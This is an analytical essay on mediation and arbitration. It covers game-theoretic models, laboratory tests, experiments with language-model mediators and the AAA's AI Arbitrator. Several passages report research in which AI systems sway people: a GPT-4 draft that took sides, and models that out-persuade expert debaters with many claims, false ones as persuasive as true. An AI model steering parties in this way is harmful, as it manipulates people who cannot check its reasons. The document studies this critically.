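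Hörner and colleagues found that the mediator can do better by hiding some of what she knows. When a strong party meets a weak one, she proposes 70 for the strong party with probability 0.625 and an equal split otherwise. The strong party's average is then 0.625 × 70 + 0.375 × 50 = 62.5, the same as under arbitration. (The probability happens to equal the share of the pie that the arbitrator gives the strong party, but this is a coincidence.) She treats the other pairs as the arbitrator does.

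The equal split works because a strong party that receives it cannot tell why. Its opponent may be strong, in which case the mediator proposes 50 half the time, or weak, in which case she does so with probability 0.375. Since the two kinds of opponent are equally common, the chance that this one is weak is

0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5) = 3/7.

Fighting is therefore worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 to the strong party, the same as the mediator's proposal, so it has no reason to refuse. The weak party accepts too, since it would get less by fighting. The parties accept every proposal, so conflict happens only when the mediator withdraws, in 12.5% of cases.

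The match would hold with other numbers too. Joining the arbitration leaves a strong party as well off on average as fighting would, and the mediator gives it the same average through three possible outcomes. If she proposes 70, it gets what it would have won by fighting, and if she withdraws, it does fight. The third outcome, an equal split, must therefore also be worth the same on average as fighting. So a strong party is just willing to accept an equal split whenever it is just willing to join the arbitration. The mediator also cannot do better than the arbitrator, who could always impose whatever the mediator would propose.

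| | Arbitrator | Mediator who hides strength | Mediator who reveals strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong party's share against a weak one | 62.5 | 70 or 50, averaging 62.5 | 70 |
| Two strong parties settle | 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Probability of conflict | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Average payoff to a strong party | 52.5 | 52.5 | 54 |
| Average payoff to a weak party | 43.75 | 43.75 | 40 |

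The last column also shows the best result the parties could get by telling each other the truth directly, with a public lottery to decide when the talks collapse. A weak party is more willing to admit its weakness to a mediator who may not tell the opponent. Hörner and colleagues proved that simple direct talks cannot match the mediator here, even if the parties sometimes lie. They could not rule out that much longer conversations would do better, but they found no gain from a second round in simulations.

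### What the equivalence depends on

With these payoffs, hiding a party's strength helps only if between 40% and about 57% of parties are strong. Above that range, a strong party is so likely to meet another strong party that it accepts an equal split without help. Below that range, the arbitrator's best rule already gives a strong party 70 against a weak one, and the mediator can openly propose the same split.

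The kind of secret matters too. In the model, one party's strength affects what the other would get from fighting. A contractor's private knowledge of how good her evidence is would be a secret of this kind. Fey and Ramsay, whose work Hörner and colleagues compare with their own, found that a go-between gave no advantage when the secret was only how costly each side would find the conflict, as it would be if the contractor privately dreaded a year in court.

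The most demanding assumption is that the third party will keep her promise to walk away. When both parties are strong, an equal split would save both of them 15 points, and a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to propose it. If the parties expect her to do so, weak ones will claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may be no more effective than direct talks. An arbitrator who cannot commit to quitting, and is therefore known to always impose a settlement, does even worse, because no rule she could follow would get both parties to agree to take part.

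This adds to the reasons in the Model Standards for not paying a mediator by results. A mediator paid that way has a reason never to give up a case, and if she never does, she has no way to get the parties to be honest with her.

### When binding power does help

In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009), Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a model where only one side has private information. Suppose a building's owner has to decide how much to spend on rewiring. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000, and only the electrician knows it. The owner wants to spend the right amount, but the electrician always wants her to spend $25,000 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they want, measured in units of $100,000. The electrician's bias, b, is therefore 1/4.

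If the owner learns nothing, her best choice is $50,000, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The electrician reports to a neutral third party, who names an amount that the owner may ignore under mediation but has to spend under arbitration.

Under the arbitration rule that is best for the owner, the electrician gets whatever amount he asks for, up to a cap of 1 − b, or $75,000. When the right amount is below $50,000, he asks for $25,000 too much, and the owner's loss is (1/4)² = 0.0625. When it is above $50,000, the cap applies, so she spends $75,000 and her loss averages about 0.021. Her average loss across both cases is 1/24, or about 0.042.

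A mediator cannot apply this rule. If the right amount were $30,000, she would have to recommend $55,000. The owner would know to subtract $25,000 and spend $30,000, so the electrician would inflate his report. Because the owner is free to ignore a recommendation, it has to be the amount she would choose herself, given everything she can infer from it. Goltsman and colleagues proved that under this constraint the owner's expected loss cannot be less than b(1−b)/3, and that the best mediator achieves this minimum for any bias b up to one half. With b = 1/4, the loss is 0.0625. Mediation therefore removes a quarter of the loss from ignorance, compared with half under arbitration.

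The best mediator adds noise to her recommendations. With these numbers, one optimal rule is to recommend $25,000 if the electrician reports that the right amount is below about $16,700. If he reports more than that, the mediator recommends about $58,300 nine times out of ten and $25,000 otherwise. Without the noise, the owner would infer from the low recommendation that the job needs very little, and she would spend about $8,300. An electrician with a small job would rather exaggerate than accept that. Because the low recommendation sometimes covers a large job, the owner is willing to spend $25,000 when she hears it, and the electrician doesn't gain by exaggerating.

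Noise is useful in both models, but it hurts the parties only in the second. Hörner's parties care only about averages, so replacing a certain 62.5 with a lottery between 70 and 50 does not hurt them. The owner and the electrician dislike an error twice as large more than twice as much, so every random recommendation does them some harm. The models also differ in what a party can do after refusing. A party that rejects a proposal in the first model can only fight, whereas the owner can use the information in a recommendation against the electrician who supplied it. Binding power protects the electrician from that.

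Moving from mediation to arbitration reduces both parties' expected losses, the owner's from 0.0625 to 0.042 and the electrician's from 0.125 to 0.042. An owner who insists on her right to refuse is therefore worse off than one who gives it up in advance, because people will tell her less. The arbitrator also gains little real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, from her formal right to decide, since the electrician gets exactly the amount he wants in half of all cases.

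### The theory in the laboratory

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested Hörner's mediator on 144 people, most of them undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. The payoffs were the same as in the example above, with a pie of 100 that conflict shrank to 70. In six of the 12 sessions, each participant had a one-half chance of being strong in each round, and in the other six the chance was one-third. The software drew new strengths and anonymous opponents every round. Participants earned $28 on average.

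Each session compared three procedures. In direct talks, the two members of a pair sent each other a message ("strong", "weak" or nothing) and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70, or walked out. They had peace if neither walked out and their demands totaled at most 100. With the computer mediator, they sent the same messages privately to a program, which proposed a division or withdrew. Each of them then accepted or rejected any proposal. The program followed the theoretically optimal rule, which the researchers displayed on a screen at the front of the room throughout. In the third procedure, another participant played the mediator and could respond to the messages in any way.

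When a third of participants were strong, the computer followed a harsher rule. It always withdrew if both parties said they were strong, and it also withdrew from a quarter of the pairs in which one said it was strong and the other weak. The rule had to be harsher because a weak person who posed as strong would usually meet another weak person and collect 70, which made lying more tempting. As a result, the best possible peace rate was, surprisingly, lower than when half were strong.

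| | Direct talks | Participant as mediator | Computer mediator | Theory's best case for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak participants who said so (half strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak participants who said so (a third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that avoided conflict (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Pairs that avoided conflict (a third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

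As the theory predicted, the private channel encouraged honesty. Weak participants were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. Strong participants mostly told the truth under every procedure, over 80% of the time when half were strong and over 65% when a third were. Yet conflict was about as common with the computer mediator as with no mediator. When half the participants were strong, conflict was more than three times as common as the predicted 12.5%.

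Part of the shortfall arose because some participants still falsely claimed to be strong, which made it more likely that the program would receive two claims of strength and withdraw. More surprisingly, only 64% of the strong participants who had reported their strength honestly accepted the equal split, although the theory depends on all of them doing so. Weak participants who had admitted their weakness accepted 89% of proposals that gave them 30.

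### How a little lying spoils the equal split

The optimal rule leaves no margin for error. A strong party accepts 50 because fighting is worth exactly 50, which is true only if everyone tells the truth. Suppose 10% of weak parties claim to be strong. When both parties report strength, one of them may now be weak, so a strong party offered an equal split is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent. The chance rises from 42.9% to 43.7%, which raises the value of fighting from 50 to about 50.3. A strong party that cares only about its payoff should now refuse the split.

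When one strong party refuses, other strong parties have a further reason to refuse. If a strong opponent is going to reject the equal split anyway, accepting it cannot prevent the fight. Accepting then matters only against a weak opponent, and a strong party gets 70 by fighting a weak one. So once strong parties expect each other to refuse, all of them do. Casella and colleagues proved that any lying by either type, however rare, leads all strong parties to refuse whenever the optimal rule relies on hiding strength. Even if everyone is honest, refusal by all strong parties is a second equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

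If strong parties reject every equal split, conflict rises from 12.5% to almost 44%, even when nearly everyone is honest. Peace survives only between two weak parties (25% of pairs) and where the mediator gives 70 to a strong party facing a weak one (another 31.25%).

Strong participants accepted well over half of these proposals, although in theory none should accept 50 once people lie. Accepting was slightly against their own interest, but there was no visible sign that they were deferring to the computer, since strong participants who had been honest accepted 68% of equal splits from a fellow participant. (The comparison is loose, because the same proposal implied different things about the opponent under the two procedures.) An equal split is also an obvious focal point. Casella and colleagues found little sign that cautious people accepted to avoid a gamble, since the participants who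 accepted most often were, if anything, less likely to play safe in the practice rounds. They favour the simpler explanation that the mistake reduced people's payoffs very little. Although individual errors together led to a great deal of conflict in these sessions, 93% of participants lost less than 5% of their best available payoff through their choices when they were strong, and 64% did when they were weak.

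A rule that tolerates some lying might do better, and Casella and colleagues recommend testing such rules. If the mediator stopped hiding the parties' strength, the best peace rate with half the parties strong would fall from 87.5% to 80%, but a little lying would no longer make honest strong parties reject her proposals. The study's sessions with fewer strong participants suggest that this would not fully solve the problem, because the computer's rule there hid nothing and still produced no more peace than direct talks.

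In those sessions, strong participants caused much of the trouble by pretending to be weak and then rejecting the equal split that the computer proposed. Doing this did not change their own payoffs. An honest strong party gets 70 from a weak opponent, whether they settle or fight, and 35 from a strong one, because the computer withdraws. A strong party that pretends to be weak and fights every time gets the same amounts, but its weak opponent loses the 30 that a settlement would have given it. Casella and colleagues suggest that these participants may have wanted to decide for themselves when to start a conflict rather than leave that to the computer. If so, some people value the power to refuse for its own sake. The experiment cannot show how much they would give up for that power, since they did not have to give up anything.

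A mediator's private channel has improved results in at least one simpler setting. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) studied a game in which only one side has information to share. Mediation made senders more likely to use different messages for different facts, and payoffs rose moderately. Senders still revealed less through the mediator than the theory predicted. Both experiments found this shortfall in honesty, but it did less damage in the simpler game, where fewer things could go wrong.

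### Mediators who do not want to quit

The participants who played mediator faced the commitment problem themselves. Casella and colleagues paid them 60 if both parties accepted a proposal, 20 if either rejected it and 40 for withdrawing, so that withdrawing was attractive when a deal looked unlikely. Their choices broadly resembled the computer's, but they withdrew too rarely. When half the participants were strong and both parties claimed to be strong, the human mediators withdrew 36% of the time, while the optimal rule requires 50%.

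Weak participants were less honest with these mediators than with the computer, as one would expect if they thought lying was less likely to backfire. After controls, peace was about 8 percentage points less common with these mediators than in direct talks. This is weak evidence about professionals, because the mediators were untrained, changed every round, and had no reputation to protect, and nobody knew what rule they were following. Casella and colleagues think that a professional with a long career can credibly promise to walk away, and they cite a 1994 article for lawyers in which Brown and Ayres described practical ways to do so.

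Software has an advantage here if the parties can inspect its rule and trust that nobody will override it. Nobody in the experiment could persuade the computer to make another proposal. A language model that writes each proposal from scratch has no fixed rule for the parties to inspect, and a company that markets its service by the number of cases it settles would have a reason to remove any instruction to quit.

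### Refusing without the facts

In Hörner's model, the parties are always free to refuse the mediator's proposal. Nobody accepts under pressure or out of deference, and a strong party that accepts 50 has calculated the odds correctly. But in 37.5% of the cases where a strong party meets a weak one, or nearly one in five of all disputes, the strong party accepts 50 when it could have had 70 by fighting. It would have refused if it had known what the mediator knew, and the mediator chose the proposal to keep it from finding out.

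One can defend this as an ordinary bargain. The strong party knew the rule before it came, it does as well on average as it would by staying away, and its opponent had a right to confidentiality. The mediator also told no lie. But under the Model Standards, parties should make an informed choice about the outcome as well as the process, and the strong party was informed only about the process. The settlement would collapse if that party knew the missing fact.

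The stronger reason to doubt that the parties are in control is that somebody has to choose the rule. The first table compares a mediator who hides strength with one who reveals it. Every party accepts both mediators' proposals, so a record of refusals would not distinguish them. But strong parties average 52.5 when strength is hidden and 54 when it is revealed, while weak parties average 43.75 and 40. The choice of rule moves money from one group to the other and changes how many disputes end in a fight. If the designer cares only about avoiding conflict, strong parties receive only what fighting would have given them, and weak parties get the whole benefit of peace.

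The parties also have to trust the mediator to follow the rule she has announced. Suppose she secretly proposes an equal split every time a strong party meets a weak one. Strong parties still believe that the chance of a weak opponent is 3/7, when it is now 2/3, so they keep accepting. Their average falls to 46.25, less than they would have had without mediation, and the settlement rate does not change. A contractor with only one dispute sees one proposal and cannot tell that the mediator has broken the rule. An insurer with hundreds of disputes would expect to be offered 70 in nearly a third of the cases where it is strong, and would soon notice that this never happened.

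Some working AI systems already deal with people before the two sides meet, though none runs anything like Hörner's rule. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system built on a language model that prepares people for a negotiation. Its developers want it to complement the human mediator who runs the joint session. A system that heard from both sides at that stage and later proposed terms would have the information that gives Hörner's mediator her influence. To find out how it had used that information, an auditor would need both the confidential reports and the proposals from many cases. The settlements and the number of people who rejected them would not be enough.

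## Experiments with AI mediators

The computer mediator in the Columbia experiment could only propose a division or withdraw. A language model can also calm an angry seller, ask for evidence, reword an insult or describe a package of terms that neither side had considered. Most experiments with such mediators test whether they help people settle, and few examine who chooses the terms.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

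In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in an invented dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a negative review of the other. The two can bargain over the refund (full, partial or none), whether each review stays up, and apologies.

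The buyer was always OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hale and Gratch used a model because these disputes usually collapse when a seller answers anger with anger, and many human buyers never get angry. Each seller first divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered. Sellers received a $3.50 fee and could earn up to $3.00 more by winning the issues they had valued most. GPT-4o's points were fixed at 57 for a refund, 16 for removing the seller's review, 14 for keeping its own review up and 13 for an apology. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. Walking away scored zero for both sides and cost the seller the bonus.

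In the AI condition, a small model (GPT-5 mini) read each new message and rated from one to ten whether the mediator should step in. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote to both parties. The human mediators were online workers with nearly the same instructions. They were to let the parties settle by themselves if possible, but to intervene if the talk became heated, stuck or confused, if one side made unreasonable demands, or if someone asked for help. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, and neither could impose anything. Sellers learned in a debriefing at the end which of the others were AI.

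| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in a walk-away | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 0.38 | 0.07 | – |
| Change in the seller's negative emotion | 0.24 to 0.18 | Not significant | Not significant |

Walk-aways were least common with the AI mediator, but chance could easily have produced the differences between groups (p = 0.53). The groups were too small to reliably detect a difference unless it was at least about 27 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The disputes were also unusually hard to settle. About half collapsed, compared with roughly one in five when earlier researchers ran the same scenario without a mediator. People were able to refuse, at least when refusing cost them no more than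 $3.00, but some of the refusals came from GPT-4o, which had no money at stake.

The emotion scores come from another model, GPT-4.1, which rated the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. Its ratings correlated moderately with people's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness or fear. Anger might also fade after a peak without intervention. To test this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened in the unmediated disputes, and negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points.

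### Who gained from the trade-offs

The AI and human mediators differed most in what they said. A mediator could speak after every message from the buyer or seller. The AI suggested a trade-off at an average of 38% of these opportunities, and the human mediators did so at 7%. The human suggestions that Hale and Gratch quote are also vaguer. One human mediator observed that if a refund was impossible, something else would have to be given up. In one message, the AI offered two worked-out packages, including a 20% store credit and an arrangement for return shipping, neither of which was on the original list of issues.

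A trade-off creates value only if the parties care about different things. Suppose a seller puts 60 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 20 on avoiding a refund. If they swap a full refund for the removal, the buyer gains 57 points and gives up 14, while the seller gains 60 and gives up 20. The average seller in the study put about 30 points on the review and 39 on the refund, and would lose points in the same swap. Hale and Gratch measure this potential for joint gains on a scale from zero, when both sides divide their points identically, to one, when they value entirely different issues. The first seller scores about 0.44 against GPT-4o, and the average seller about 0.08.

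They then tested whether the AI's advantage over human mediators grew with this potential. The advantage in the two sides' combined points did grow, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The interaction was significant for the seller's own points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). Because a walk-away counts as zero, a mediator could raise the average by finding better deals or by preventing more walk-aways, and the result doesn't separate the two effects.

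Hale and Gratch acknowledge that they did not show an effect on the settlement rate or establish that the trade-off suggestions or the calmer tone caused the joint gains. They also say the findings may not apply to disputes between two people, to trained mediators or to face-to-face conversations. For the question of control, the most serious of these limits is that the buyer was an AI. Every settlement needed GPT-4o's agreement, and one language model may respond to another's proposals quite differently than an angry customer would.

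### What a mediator changes by talking

A mediator who cannot impose terms still chooses which terms to mention. The table below uses the study's method to score each package for GPT-4o and for a seller with average preferences, excluding apologies. Each package removes both reviews.

| Package the mediator names | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 73 | 30 | 103 |
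| Partial refund | 44.5 | 49.5 | 94 |
| No refund | 16 | 69 | 85 |

All three packages leave both sides better off than walking away. If the parties are stuck and accept the first workable deal they hear, the mediator's choice of package decides whether the seller gets 30 points or 69. A mediator trying to maximise the total points would propose the full refund, regardless of who was right about the listing, because the buyer cares more about the refund than the seller does.

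Many parties would answer with a package of their own, but the mediator can see both sides' points and knows roughly how little each would accept, which the seller has to guess. A commercial AI mediator called Adri is in a similar position. According to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, it interviews each party privately about what happened and what a resolution would look like, then opens with its own proposal. The parties therefore start bargaining from a figure neither of them chose.

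Mediators also influence how the parties hear each other. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) described an early platform that used GPT-4 to reword hostile messages, draft messages for a human mediator and, experimentally, write to the parties directly. In one example, a person complaining about a water leak swears at the other party and ends with "Fix it or I will see you in court!" GPT-4's version says it would be great to find a solution before considering legal action. It is more polite, but it also turns an ultimatum into a remote possibility, and the threat of court may have been the writer's main source of bargaining power. The sender can still send the original. The platform offers a rewording when it finds words on a list of inflammatory terms or when the user asks for one, so an outrageous demand in courteous language doesn't trigger an offer automatically.

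In another example, about a camera that broke in the post, the human mediator told GPT-4 only to ask about the camera's model, value and condition. GPT-4's draft also told the seller that part of the responsibility lay in how the item was packaged. Westermann and colleagues noticed that this could amount to taking sides. They point out that the parties are free to disregard a mediator, unlike an adjudicator, but warn that biased or inaccurate messages could still push the negotiation towards an unfair outcome. They did not test how often this happens.

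An AI mediator's smooth wording can win approval from people outside the dispute. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes and had evaluators compare GPT-4o's interventions with their own in blind ratings. Evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention type as better than or equal to the human choice in 62% of cases, though they preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human one in 19. They rated its messages as better or equal in 84%. None of the writers or evaluators had experience as mediators, and there were no live parties to accept or refuse an intervention.

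One of those disputes concerned a person who wanted an embarrassing picture removed from social media. The human writer told the other party to delete it because keeping it up without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny, and the evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message. Tan and colleagues explain that evaluators often marked down human messages for assigning fault or dictating a solution, which mediators are usually supposed to avoid. If the legal point was correct, though, GPT-4o's message left out the complainant's best argument.

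Hale and Gratch also had to choose when the mediator would intervene. They set the threshold at seven because, in an earlier test on recorded disputes, that value produced more interventions in those that ended in impasse. In related work, *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale and Kim (2025) had found that GPT intervened more when frustration was high, and that outside raters generally thought its interventions more effective than those of novice humans. Intervening at such moments makes sense, but it can interrupt one party just as their pressure is starting to work. The instruction to respond to "unreasonable demands" gives the mediator even more influence, because it has to decide which demands are unreasonable.

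A mediator may harden someone's position before the parties meet, even without proposing any terms. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* reports an experiment in which 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates by talking to either an AI system or a professional mediator for about ten minutes. Affirming remarks appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages and 18.9% of the professionals'. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a professional rated them 0.36 lower. The paper suggests that too much validation may have entrenched people, and changes to the prompts reduced the AI's rate of affirmation to 16.8%. The sample is small, and the link between affirmation and entrenchment is only a correlation.

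### The Habermas Machine

The largest experiments with an AI mediator concern political opinions, where people can agree on a statement without having to divide anything. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately wrote a short opinion.

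The system uses two language models. The first drafts many group statements from the members' opinions. The second predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and returns the winning statements. Members then rank the winners themselves, write criticisms of the top statement and receive revised versions. They know that an algorithm wrote the statements.

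To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the system's statements more strongly, even when the analysis controlled for those statements being longer. The human mediators were amateurs, like those in the jersey experiment.

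Group members' opinions also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. After mediation, the gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. The convergence may be due more to the mediation process than to the AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won.

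More of the movement was towards the majority, whose support grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority. Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements had caused this and found no link between how many statements leaned towards the majority and how far people moved. The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.36, more than their average 29% share of the group. However, the researchers did not plant a slanted statement to see whether people would endorse it, which would have been a more direct test.

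The designers also have to decide how the simulated election works. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the election contributed more to the high endorsement than any other part of the system. The paper presents the counting rule as a transparent, adjustable way to define fairness, which a designer could use to give minorities more influence. The rules tried in an earlier version of the system ranged from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member. Participants could reject any statement, but the designers had already decided whose dissatisfaction would count when the system chose which statements to show them.

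Critics have focused on these choices. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms, including Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus as its goal, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, optimisation target and aggregation method all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. An essay in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues answer part of this criticism by noting that a group statement may record a disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion.

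*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them any of the AI's output. People who distrust an AI mediator may therefore refuse to take part, which would leave experiments with volunteers who are more inclined to accept what it writes.

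### Persuading one person and mediating between two

Language models are very good at changing a single listener's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised listeners' agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

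The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. If a settlement proposal comes with pages of reasons, the number of reasons may therefore help to convince a party who cannot check them.

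These findings do not transfer directly to mediation. A persuader needs to move one person in one direction, while a mediator in a dispute over money needs two people with opposed interests to accept the same figure. An argument that persuades the seller to accept less may encourage the buyer to hold out for an even lower price. If both read the same message, the party it hurts can reply to it. The parties also know a lot about their own case, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators as persuaders, and they caution that such negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

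Private meetings remove some of these obstacles. A mediator who talks to each side alone can tell the buyer that his evidence is weak and the seller that a bad review will cost her more than a refund, without either hearing what the other was told. The mediator is then persuading one person at a time, which is closer to the situation in which the AI did well.

Even a temporary persuasive effect can matter in mediation. When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A voter loses little if their opinion drifts back, but a contractor who signs a settlement at the end of the conversation is still bound by it after the arguments stop seeming convincing.

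### Does the AI label matter?

None of this shows that parties defer to AI mediators, because an AI system may simply find terms that the parties would have reached anyway. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* describes a practitioner's informal test in which a model read the papers from 12 disputes and each time proposed a figure within 10% of the actual settlement. The practitioner had carefully refined the prompts first, so the accuracy may not hold for new cases. But a party who accepted a figure that close to the actual settlement would have given up very little control.

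The closest experiment on AI labels is a web study with 1,000 participants, presented at the *ALSA 2025 meeting*. It tested separately the use of a chatbot to run the mediation and the use of AI to draft the settlement plan. Participants were initially sceptical of AI mediation but became less so after trying it, and they often judged the AI's plans fairer and more accurate than those drafted by humans. Neither use of AI significantly changed their willingness to accept the plan. This is some evidence against the idea that people sign because a machine made the proposal, but it is not decisive, because the plans themselves may have differed and the study could have missed a small effect.

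Other studies apply the AI label to roles other than mediator. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players' opening offers were about 0.73 points lower for opponents labelled AI than for opponents labelled human. That is a substantial penalty when the average offer to a human was a little over three points, but those opponents were bargaining for a share for themselves, which a mediator does not do. *For Me or Against Me?* asked people to imagine a workplace dispute resolved by either a human resources manager or an AI system, which tests reactions to a ruling. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Their own listeners were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so trust in AI as a source is unlikely to explain much of the AI's persuasive advantage.

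No published study appears to have measured how often people accept a settlement because an AI proposed it, or to have had an AI mediator offer a deliberately skewed proposal and counted how many people sign it.

### An experiment that would isolate deference

The shop dispute can serve as the test case, with two people playing the contractor and the client. As before, refusal leads to a $30,000 payment to the contractor and costs each side $8,000, so the contractor ends up with $22,000 and the client pays $38,000 in total. Here, though, the payment is automatically set at the amount the documents support when read correctly. The experimenter explains this rule to both participants but doesn't tell them the figure, which they have to work out from the documents, and pays them in proportion to how well they do.

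Each pair receives one written proposal, and each party votes on it once, in private. A deal requires both parties to accept. A party that prefers the proposal to the result of refusing should therefore accept whatever the other party does, because its vote makes no difference if the other refuses. This stops the proposal from working as a focal point. If the parties know that the documents alone determine what happens after a refusal, they also can't use the proposal to predict a later ruling.

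Some pairs would receive a proposal of $30,000, which both sides should accept. Others would receive a skewed proposal, either $20,000, which would leave the contractor $2,000 worse off than refusing, or $40,000, which would do the same to the client. The reasons given for each figure would read equally well. For each figure, the experimenter would tell a third of the pairs that an AI system wrote the proposal, a third that an experienced mediator with the same record of accuracy wrote it, and the rest nothing about its source. If more contractors signed the $20,000 proposal when it was attributed to the AI than when it was attributed to the mediator, the difference would show deference to the AI. Comparing either group with the pairs given the unattributed proposal would show how much a trusted source adds, although some of that effect could be sensible reliance on a good record.

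Another group would be told that the documents support $30,000. A contractor in this group who signs for $20,000 can't be relying on the source to tell her what the documents support. If more of these contractors signed for $20,000 when the AI was named as the source, that would be the clearest evidence of deference, because they would be following the AI against what they already knew.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the jersey study. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% takes about 390 people under each label, for each figure tested. The experimenter would also have to mislead some participants about who wrote the proposal and tell them afterwards, or collect enough drafts to find a mistake that both a model and a human mediator had made.

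In a second stage, the mediator could talk to each party privately before the vote, with the final proposal unchanged. If many more contractors then signed for $20,000, the conversations would have changed their decision. Researchers could use the transcripts to determine whether the mediator had given the contractors better information or only more information.

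## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator and Resolution Simulator

The AI mediators in those experiments could only propose terms. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit organisation that administers arbitrations and mediations, offers a service called the AI Arbitrator, in which an AI system drafts a ruling that binds both sides once a human arbitrator signs it. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone.

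The American Arbitration Association assures parties on its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, that the system does not decide cases on its own. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), parties who choose the process consent to have the system "make a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and issues as the award. The two descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different amounts of human work. The true amount depends on how often arbitrators change the preliminary decision.

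### One construction claim from filing to award

Suppose the contractor in the shop dispute files her $40,000 claim with the service. The table combines the rules, in force since 18 February 2026, with the association's description of the workflow.

| Step | What the system does | What the parties can change | What the human arbitrator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting in | Nothing yet | Either can decline | Not yet appointed |
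| Submissions | Describes each party's exhibits and legal sources | Each writes its own case and can edit the descriptions | Nothing |
| Case summary | Summarises the claims, positions and issues, with a timeline | They can comment | Takes the comments into account |
| Appointment | Selects the arbitrator from the association's roster | They can object, but cannot pick a replacement | Must disclose any conflict of interest |
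| Analysis | Lists the key issues and analyses them | Nothing, because they never see it | Can edit the issues and comment on the analysis |
| Draft award | Writes the award with brief reasons | Nothing, because they never see it | Can approve, edit or rewrite any part |
| After signature | Nothing | They can ask for clerical corrections or go to court | Can correct only clerical or calculation errors |

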